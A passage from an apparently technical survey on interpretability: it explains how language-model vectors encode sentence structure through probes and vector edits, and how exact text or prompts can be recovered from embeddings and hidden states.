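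Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the vectors the formula leaves out. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with different nouns and verbs. The formula explained over 90 percent of the variation in the vectors of three sentence-embedding models. For the vectors of three language models at the full stop, they report only that it explained over 60 percent. Even for such simple sentences, a good part of a full-stop vector may encode something other than the two nouns and the verb in their positions. The unexplained part need not matter for the task. In small recurrent networks, the formula explained 94 percent of the variation on average, but the original decoders still got 99.97 percent of outputs right when given the formula's imitations of the vectors.

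Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to construct linear probes by the dual-vector method, which performed about as well as trained probes. This may explain why linear probes work, since reading out a position is a linear operation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a related probe for OthelloGPT, a Transformer that plays Othello. The probe treats the squares as positions and the colours on them as symbols, and recovers the board from the model's hidden state.

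### Replacing a language model's own vectors

The full-stop experiments used newly trained decoders, so they can't show whether a language model itself uses this structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the researchers therefore also replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with imitations while it worked on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They did this at all 25 layers for every token in the part of the prompt that varied, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer.

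The best scheme used task-specific positions, such as "adjective of the object". In this scheme, each token's vector contained its own token and all earlier ones. With these imitations, GPT-OSS's accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below normal on any task. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse.

Edits to the real vectors also worked. When the researchers edited the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite" from the object to the subject, GPT-OSS answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time. Replacing a word usually required editing only that word's own vectors. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the later tokens' vectors, so the information about structure was apparently spread across more tokens.

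On the grammar tasks, simple word order had given nearly as good an imitation as grammatical position, so these edits might have changed only the order. The researchers tested this with two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first it moves from a phrase describing the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence would also work on the other. When the task was to change the tense, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind. With relative clauses, mismatched edits sometimes worked too. In the worst case, they worked 39 and 61 percent of the time,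 while the matching edits worked at least 98 percent of the time.

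## Recovering dependency trees from distances between word vectors

The edits to GPT-OSS suggested that a language model spreads a sentence's structure over the vectors of many tokens. Because each word in context has its own vector, the tree doesn't have to fit into a single one. For a sentence of 20 words, BERT-large produces 20 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The number of vectors gives the number of words, so a probe that receives all of them only has to recover which words belong together.

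In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed that the distances between word vectors might store the dependency tree. Their structural probe applies a linear map to the vectors to remove information irrelevant to syntax, then tests whether words that are close together in the tree also have vectors that are close together.

### Turning distances into a tree

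The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase cats", the verb is linked to both nouns, so each noun is at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from the other noun. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because the linked words are exactly those at distance 1, but they don't show which word in each linked pair is the head.

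Word vectors also encode meaning, spelling and much else, so the raw distances between them needn't follow the tree. The probe therefore multiplies each word vector h by a matrix B before measuring. Its predicted distance between words u and v is

d(u, v) = ‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖².

The language model stays frozen, and training adjusts only B. For each sentence of n words with a known tree, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |tree distance(u, v) − d(u, v)|,

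summed over all pairs of words. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Suppose B sends "dogs" to the point (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1). The squared distance from "chase" to each noun is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 1² + 1² = 2. All three match the distances in the tree. The ordinary distance between the nouns would be √2, which is less than their tree distance of 2.

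For three words, ordinary distances can match the tree if the points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. But in "dogs chase cats today", the verb has three neighbours, each at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, every two of these neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can match this tree if "today" gets a new direction, (0, 0, 1), and the other points gain a third coordinate of 0. The same method works for any tree. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 directions, so 64 dimensions can hold an exact copy of any tree with up to 65 words.

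Trained distances are never exact, so the probe turns them into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. If the predicted distances in "dogs chase cats" were 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7, with the longest between the nouns, this method would still give the correct tree.

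The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. A prediction that linked "dogs" to "cats" and "cats" to "chase" would get one of the two true links right and score 50 percent. Both trees always have n − 1 links, so UUAS doesn't have to balance missing links against extra ones, as labelled F1 does for decoded parse trees.

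Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. The probe fits ‖Bh‖² to this depth, where h is the word's vector. Of two linked words, the shallower one is the head.

### What the first structural probes found

Hewitt and Manning probed BERT and ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs, using the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. The table shows the UUAS, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe picked the right root.

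| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Distance correlation | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
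| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

In the first row, linking every word to its right-hand neighbour gets nearly half of the tree right without any language model, which shows how local English syntax is. The second row shows that the probe couldn't build trees from isolated words, although it could often identify the root, presumably because a word's own vector shows whether it is a verb.

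The untrained LSTM is a stronger baseline, as it was in Conneau and colleagues' tests on single sentence vectors. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple variations on the chain of neighbours. Training ELMo raised its score by 17 points, much more than training added in most of the sentence-vector tests.

Reducing the output of B to 64 or 128 dimensions did not lower accuracy for any of the three models. The probe therefore uses only a small part of each 768- or 1,024-dimensional vector to recover the tree.

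Several variants drop one of the original restrictions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduces a polar probe to supply the missing labels and arrows. The probe still uses the length of B(hᵤ − hᵥ) for distance, but it also uses the direction of that vector for the type of link. Training aligns the vectors for links of the same type, such as subject and verb, and makes those for different types perpendicular. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces the linear map with a more flexible one. Arps and colleagues describe a Poincaré probe, which recovers better trees from BERT by measuring distances in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree can grow with depth. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a study in which a single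 linear probe on multilingual BERT could reconstruct tree distances in every language tested, so the languages seem to share the relevant directions.

### Is the probe just an unusual parser?

The structural probe learns from parsed sentences and outputs parse trees, which is also what a parser does. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, therefore asked what its unusual training method was good for. They kept the same distance function, with the same matrix B, and changed only the loss:

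loss = (total distance along the true tree) − (total distance along the predicted tree).

The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the prediction is right. This is a standard way to train a parser. The loss doesn't depend on the distances between unlinked words, as long as the correct links are the shortest. For "dogs chase cats", the loss would be zero if each linked pair were 1 apart and "dogs" and "cats" were 1.1 apart. Training the structural probe would push that 1.1 towards 2, the number of links between the two words in the tree.

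On multilingual BERT, the parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages. In English, its lead was 11.1 points. That is twice the gap between ELMo and BERT-large in the original study, so the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of model. (The two studies used different treebanks and layers, so the comparison is only rough.)

On distance correlation, however, the structural probe beat the parser in all nine languages. But when Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the distances by counting links in the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in favour of the parser. The parser's raw distances had been poor because its training did not require them to be accurate.

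Hall Maudslay and colleagues saw no reason for a probe to differ from a simple parser, and tentatively recommended UUAS as the measure. Hewitt and Manning had already said that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, so this does not refute their original claim. They were testing whether the distance between every pair of word vectors reflects the words' distance in the tree, which is a claim about the geometry of the whole space. For the broader question of whether a linear map can expose the tree, the parser is the better test, and the structural probe underestimates how much tree structure can be recovered.

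### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe trained on ordinary text can also get help from meaning. A reader can guess who did what from the words "dog", "bone" and "chewed" alone. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed such clues by replacing words with invented ones that look English, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They made 1,361 forms by adding regular endings to a list of invented words, and used each form only in place of a real word of the same grammatical category. They kept the word order and words like "the" and "of". For example, "the dogs chewed the old bone" might become "the plobs throned the old sneft" (an illustration, not one of their sentences), which has the same tree.

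The structural probe and the parser-style probe were trained on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and then tested on grammatical nonsense sentences. If the probes relied only on grammar, their scores should have stayed the same. All the scores fell, and the parser-style probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average.

The models' remaining lead over the baselines depended on the probe. With the parser-style probe, all three models stayed above every baseline, and BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the vectors of isolated words with position information. With the structural probe, the margins were much smaller. BERT's lead in distance correlation over the most common tree for each sentence length, a baseline that ignores the words, shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2, at 0.580, fell just below the chain-of-neighbours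 baseline, at 0.584.

So the probes had used meaning, but the drop in their scores may not measure how much. The language model had never seen the invented words, so their vectors may be odd in ways that make a probe trained on normal vectors less accurate. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledged that the probes might be at fault, and said that a fair test of the models would train the probes on nonsense as well, but they didn't have enough invented words to do that. When Arps and colleagues made nonsense from real words instead, their constituency scores fell only moderately, which suggests that the unfamiliar words caused part of the earlier drop.

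Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also objected that the target itself is too easy. Five words can form only 125 different trees without arrows or labels. With a root and 36 possible labels for the links, the number is

5 × 125 × 36⁴ ≈ 1.05 billion.

A probe can do well on the first task by learning which of a few tree shapes are common. This objection is fair for short sentences, but a 20-word sentence has 20¹⁸ possible trees, even without labels on the edges.

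### How much of the score comes from nearby words

Most studies that use syntactic probes now report success. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, most often with the best results in the middle layers. The reviewers warn that journals and conferences may favour positive findings. The evidence is also narrow, since 69 percent of the articles cover only English and 58 percent of the individual results come from BERT and its variants.

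An average score over a treebank can hide a simple strategy, most obviously linking adjacent words. The original results limit how much of the score this strategy can explain. Links between adjacent words make up 48.9 percent of the total. BERT-large scored 82.5, so even if it recovered all of those, it must also have recovered at least 33.6 of the remaining 51.1 points, or about two thirds of the links between non-adjacent words. For the untrained LSTM, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about a fifth.

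Proximity still strongly affects which links a probe finds. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using web text with hand-made dependency trees. They then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences, which let them vary one property at a time.

In "the mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. At a distance of three words, the probes' accuracy on the subject–verb link had already fallen by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training text join adjacent words, which would bias any probe toward linking adjacent words.

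A single prepositional phrase between subject and verb was enough to make the polar probe produce more wrong trees than right ones. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", where the noun next to the verb isn't its subject, the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article to the 2019 paper, had shown sentences in which BERT-large kept the subject close to its verb despite several nouns in between. But these were four hand-picked examples, and the article noted other errors in their trees. BERT also did somewhat better in the newer test. It has the advantage that its vector for "mouse" can use information from the verb that follows. In Mistral and Llama, that vector is complete before the verb appears, so only the verb's own vector can record which noun is the subject.

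The polar probe's errors depended on grammatical number as well as word position. The probe did worse when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, as in "the mouse by the cat moves", than when the numbers differed, as in "the mouse by the cats moves". In the second sentence, only "mouse" agrees with the verb, which evidently helped the probe. The probe also made more errors when the verb had the wrong ending.

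Depth in the tree had a separate effect. In ordinary text, links ten levels down were no easier to find with the probe than from the model's raw vectors. But the distance between words in the sentence usually mattered more than depth. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested pair and also the only adjacent one. The probes did best on such innermost pairs. Whether the probes found a word's links depended little on how predictable the word was from its context.

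Some kinds of link are much easier to recover than others. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this difference is explained by how close together the linked words are in the sentence. They scored 42 types of link separately on the Penn Treebank. The best scores were for fixed expressions, such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies", and auxiliaries of passive verbs. The worst were for links between the verbs of a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". In longer sentences, these verbs can be 17 or more words apart.

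For BERT-base, a weighted regression gave

score = 1.045 − 0.252m + 0.163s − 0.082H.

Here m is the average logarithm of the distance in words for that type of link, and s is the standard deviation of those logarithms. H measures how varied the head words are. If a type of link always joins adjacent words and has H = 1, then m and s are both 0 and the predicted score is 0.96. If the words are always four apart, m is 1.39 (with natural logarithms) and the prediction falls to 0.61. Each doubling of the distance lowers the prediction by about 0.17.

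The third quantity needs a little more explanation. Ordinary entropy would treat "said" and "stated" as no more alike than "said" and "banana". Vigneaux and colleagues counted similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y),

where p(x) is how often x is the head and Z is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads with nothing in common give H = 1. If their similarity is 0.8, H drops to −log₂(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.15. Links with more varied heads were harder to find, even after allowing for distance. This is awkward for the idea that the models represent "subject of" or "object of" abstractly, because an abstract relation shouldn't depend on which words fill it.

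Together the three quantities accounted for 74 percent of the variation between link types, and the pattern held in four other models. The regression concerns differences between types and includes the variety of heads. Long links also differ from short ones in other ways, such as joining whole clauses. For these reasons, the 74 percent doesn't measure how much of the probe's success proximity explains. One exception to the pattern is clauses like "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", where the score hardly changed with distance even though these links span the widest range of distances.

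The five models had similar peak scores:

| Model | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 |

GPT-J scored three points lower than BERT-base, although it has about fifty times as many parameters. A score of this kind probably depends on how a model arranges its vectors and whether it can use later words in the sentence, so it would be odd to conclude that GPT-J has learned less grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that such scores did not predict how well 32 models did on tests of grammatical behaviour.

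Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order. The probe's best score was 9.3 percent, which is about chance, since a random tree over 20 words gets a tenth of the links right on average. So knowing which words tend to occur in the same sentence isn't enough to produce the tree. But the score is also far below the 49 percent for linking neighbours, which means the probe couldn't recover which words were next to each other. The result therefore can't separate syntax from proximity.

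### Which tree is the right one?

A probe for dependency trees also depends on the annotation scheme used for the trees it learns. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared two schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, so in "chased the cat from the room" it joins "chased" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) joins "chased" to "from", and "from" to "room". The two trees differ by a link even if the direction of the links is ignored.

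Kulmizev and colleagues combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees. Multilingual BERT fitted UD better than SUD by 3 points in layer 7 and by 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap exceeded 10 points in the best layers. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions. Ordinary parsers did about equally well on both, scoring 89.9 percent on UD and 89.6 percent on SUD, so the SUD trees weren't inherently harder to learn.

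A bias toward linking nearby words can't explain this preference, because SUD's links are slightly shorter (3.00 words on average against 3.14) and such a bias should have favoured SUD. But SUD's trees are also taller, with an average height of 5.9 against 4.2, and the strength of the preference correlated with differences in tree shape. Since probes were later found to have difficulty with depth, the preference may come partly from the probe, and it is too early to conclude that BERT's vectors encode one style of grammar rather than the other.

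Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for structure that UD trees leave out. They trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Then they measured distances in 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
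- What did she think he ate?

In Chomsky's Minimalist Program, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. The clause "he ate" in the third question has its own tense and forms a phase containing both its subject and verb. In the second question, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat". Chen and Chin proposed that words within one phase should have more similar vectors. By their count, the subject and verb are one link apart in UD in all three questions, so a probe that recovered only UD distances should show no difference between them.

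In all 13 models, the subject and verb were closer together in the third question than in the first, and further apart in the second, in a majority of layers. The predicted distances were about 2 to 3, and they typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3. Word distance might explain the increase in the second question, where "to" comes between the subject and verb, but it can't explain the decrease in the third, because the two words are adjacent in both the first and third questions. The second and third questions also still differed when Chen and Chin used "expect" as the main verb in both. Changing the model's internal vector for the main verb moved the distances in the predicted directions in 8 of the 13 models, although this doesn't show that the models rely on phases when they produce text.

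Another possible explanation is the probes' training data. Chen and Chin checked the UD distances by running an automatic parser on their questions, but the probes had learned from a treebank annotated by hand. Some analyses treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts it two links from "eat". Chen and Chin mention this analysis and reply that the distance only has to be the same in all three questions. But "he" is one link from "ate" on any analysis, so the distances would differ under this one. If the treebank's annotators treated "him" as an object in both "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", the probe could have learned from these labels to put "he" closer to "ate" than "him" to "eat". The extra "to" might explain the remaining difference.

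The distance between "what" and the subject is evidence against this explanation. On the object analysis, "what" should be closer to "he" in the third question than to "him" in the first, but in all 13 models it was further away. Phase theory predicts that result, because the question word has to cross more boundaries. Checking how the training treebank labels these constructions would help settle the matter.

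The grammar of a programming language fixes the tree for each program, so work on code largely avoids arguments over which tree is right. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to abstract syntax trees, which show how a program's statements and expressions fit together. Its probe maps the vectors of a program's tokens into a smaller space and rebuilds the whole tree from there, including its labels. The probe worked on five pre-trained models, best in the middle layers, and, as with English, the space it needed had far fewer dimensions than the models' vectors. Code has its own version of the proximity problem, because brackets, keywords and indentation openly mark much of the structure. A probe therefore has to beat a baseline that can use those marks before its success is much evidence about the model.

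## Recovering the exact input text from one vector

If a decoder can rebuild the whole input text from one vector, then that vector determines every tree a parser can compute from the text. The choice of annotation scheme then doesn't matter, because the recovered text can be parsed into a UD tree or an SUD tree equally well. The copying network of Shi and colleagues nearly passed this test, although a tree decoder did badly on the same vectors. Since 2023, researchers have also recovered exact text from the vectors of encoders that were not trained to copy their input.

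### Text from search embeddings

Many search systems store each text as a single vector from an embedding model, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. This training doesn't require the model to keep the exact wording. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) summarizes attempts to recover the wording, including a 2020 decoder that recovered 50 to 70 percent of a sentence's words. That isn't enough to determine a tree.

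In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole passages from single vectors. Their decoder guesses a text, runs the guess through the same embedding model, and uses the difference between the resulting vector and the original to correct the guess. They tested it on passages of 32 tokens with GTR-base, an encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction brought the exact recovery rate to 41 percent, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised it to 92 percent.

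With a commercial encoder from OpenAI, the exact recovery rate was 61 percent at 32 tokens and 8 percent at about 81. The longer reconstructions still had most of the right words, and their vectors had an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals. So texts that differ in several words can have nearly the same vector. The differences can also affect the tree, as when "remains orally intubated" in one clinical note came back as "remains intubated orally".

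Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main tests with the released decoders and recovered 94 percent of texts for GTR-base at 32 tokens and 8.1 percent for OpenAI's encoder at 81 tokens. They didn't have the decoder trained on 32-token texts for OpenAI's encoder, so they tested 32-token passages with the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8 percent of them, compared with 61 percent in the original test with the 32-token decoder. The encoder was the same in both tests, so the text was evidently still recoverable from many of the vectors on which the 128-token decoder failed.

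A decoder can also gain accuracy by writing likely English, whatever the vector contains. Passwords reduce this advantage. Without special training on passwords, the 128-token decoder recovered 36 percent of easy ones, such as "josue12", and 4 percent of hard ones. The GTR-base decoder recovered none.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to two other commercial encoders, using 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

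| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

GTR-base does far worse here than in 2023, but the texts were different, and the decoder had at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate. The figures are best read as a minimum for how much information about the text the vectors contain.

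It's harder to say how much of the success comes from the vector, because Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a decoder with no vector or with the wrong one. A decoder could hardly guess 47 percent of the health instructions without a vector, but many of them may share an opening like "What are the symptoms of", which leaves less to recover. Paraphrasing the general instructions lowered the recovery rate for all three encoders, perhaps because the new wording was less familiar to the decoder. Unfamiliarity might also explain the poor results on code, since the decoders were trained on web passages.

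### A separate search for every text

Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate search for each text. They placed a trainable vector before the text at the language model's input and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text's tokens correctly.

The record of 1,568 tokens, set with Llama-3.1-8B, was for passages from books. For words picked at random from a dictionary, the limit was 792. The model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector, so the vector needs to hold less information per token. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. Fan fiction published after the models had finished training gave the same limit as the books, so memorised books don't explain the result.

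These numbers measure how much a decoder can recover from a vector, but they don't measure how much an ordinary encoder stores in one. The search has access to the text from the start and can keep adjusting the vector until the decoder outputs the right words. An encoder has to produce its vector in one pass, with the same weights for every text, including texts it wasn't trained on.

The searches also seem to follow the wording rather than the meaning. Tarasov and colleagues ran them on versions of a text that shared their first 64 tokens. The searches took the same path for the shared part, then separated immediately, even when the only change was putting the rest in lower case. The number of steps a token needed depended largely on how unlikely it was under the language model. These results do not require texts with similar trees to have similar vectors.

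The record also allows for 15 errors in the 1,568 tokens, and the model received the correct preceding text at every step. Tarasov and colleagues' models did very badly without this help.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, explain why there has to be a limit. Suppose each of the vector's d numbers lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. Then one vector has at most

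(1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ

distinguishable settings, and a model that always picks the most probable token can write at most that many different texts. There are |V|ⁿ sequences of n tokens, so some are out of reach once

n > d × log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂|V|.

This is Kuratov and colleagues' bound, except that it counts only the bits per number that the model can tell apart, rather than all the bits stored. It also predicts that recovery fails suddenly past the limit. With a vocabulary of 128,256, at most one in 128,256 sequences is reachable one token past the limit, and each further token divides that share by 128,256. Meyer and colleagues found that their bound was less than ten times what real models achieved.

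### Why different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the map from prompts to the last-token vectors that language models produce in normal use is almost surely injective, or one-to-one. This is possible even though some parts of a transformer, such as normalisation, give many different inputs the same output. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a function can merge some inputs while keeping a chosen few apart. For example, squaring gives 3 and −3 the same result, but it is one-to-one on 1, 2 and 5.

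The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. It makes three main assumptions:

- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near each point a power series describes it exactly. Many common activation functions qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
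- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For the proof, take two prompts s and s′ and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a few points on a line or a curve in a plane. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts first differ at an early token, one such setting makes an attention head copy information about that token to the last position. The probability that random starting weights make the two vectors equal is therefore zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

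For example, if a model has a single weight w, one prompt might give w² and another w + 2. These outputs are equal only at w = −1 and w = 2, and a weight drawn from a Gaussian has probability zero of equaling either number.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't push the weights onto a collision, because the weights keep a continuous distribution after each gradient step. A step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, apart from a negligible set, can't flatten any region of it.

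### Looking for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

Most pairs in such a sample are unrelated texts, which should be easy to separate. A harder test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. For Gemma 3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, again with no collisions. This test doesn't cover differences in an early token of a long prompt, which may be harder to preserve.

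Their algorithm also recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so the success didn't depend on the text being likely English.

But the algorithm uses the vectors at *all* positions. It finds the first token from the first vector, then the second token from the second vector, and so on. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials. With only the last vector, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts and no comparable way to find the tokens one at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

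The claim of invertibility in their title is thus stronger for the full set of vectors than for the last one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical definition, under which a model is invertible only if someone can find the inverse. By that definition, the theorem alone doesn't show that the last vector is invertible.

### Rounding and pooling

The theorem guarantees that two vectors differ, but not by how much. It also assumes exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and explains why it is an idealisation. Computers round weights, so the possible settings form a finite grid. The whole grid has no volume, so the argument that random weights avoid sets with no volume no longer applies. The proof also does not cover training with low-precision updates or hard limits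 on the gradients.

Von Strauss tested whether rounding gives different prompts the same vector in practice, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. There were no such collisions with ordinary 16-bit numbers or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, which is consistent with this result because they rounded the weights but kept the vectors at higher precision.

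Among the pairs whose vectors were least sensitive to changes, each changed token moved the vector less in longer prompts.

Rounding can make a text much harder to decode long before it causes collisions. When Seputis and colleagues rounded search embeddings to 8 bits, the BLEU score of the reconstructions on one collection fell from 59 to 19, while search quality didn't change. The rounded vectors probably still had enough space for the text, since even 768 eight-bit numbers can hold 6,144 bits, and a text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 needs at most about 2,200. But the decoder had learned from unrounded vectors, so training a new one on rounded vectors would help show whether rounding had removed the wording or only made it unreadable to the old decoder.

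The theorem doesn't directly cover search embeddings. GTR-base is not a decoder-only model, and many embedding models pool their token vectors, for example by averaging them. With fixed word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Context-dependent vectors will usually avoid this, and a similar proof might work for them, but for now the evidence on pooled embeddings comes from reconstruction experiments.

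### A scramble that loses nothing

A probe can fail to recover the tree even when the code is one-to-one. A code could represent each of the four formulas p ∧ r, q ∧ r, p ∨ r and q ∨ r as a vector of two numbers, where the first is 0 for ∧ and 1 for ∨, and the second is 0 for p and 1 for q. With this code, a linear probe can read the top symbol from the first number alone.

Now scramble the vectors by replacing the first number with 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they are equal:

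| Formula | Original vector | Scrambled vector |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ r | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| q ∧ r | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| p ∨ r | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| q ∨ r | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Applying the same rule again restores every original vector, so no information is lost. But the two ∧ formulas are now at opposite corners of a square, with the two ∨ formulas at the other corners. No straight line separates the ∧ formulas from the ∨ formulas, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly.

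A small non-linear probe could still learn this rule. Shuffling the roughly one billion possible vectors of 30 zeros and ones according to a secret random list would prevent that. Anyone with the list could still recover every formula and its tree. A probe without the list might memorise 100,000 training examples, but it would learn almost nothing from them about the other vectors, so it would do no better than chance on new ones.

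If the map from text to vector is one-to-one, the vector therefore contains the tree, but a simple decoder may not be able to read it. The information-theoretic argument about probes starts from the same point. The theorem applies to both trained transformers and those with random weights, so it can't explain why probes usually recover better trees from trained networks. If both networks keep the whole text, training must have made the tree easier to read rather than added it.

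## Whether the decoder did the work, and whether the network uses what it finds

If training makes a tree easier to read from a vector rather than adding the tree to it, a probe's score depends on the probe as well as the vector. A decoder trained on millions of examples, like that of Shi and colleagues, may do some of the parsing itself. Even if a decoder only reads a tree that the vector already contains, the network that produced the vector may never use that tree.

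### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. "Dog" might get the tag for past-tense verbs, and it would then keep that tag in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such a control task. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the word's tag. Selectivity compares this with the real task:

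selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

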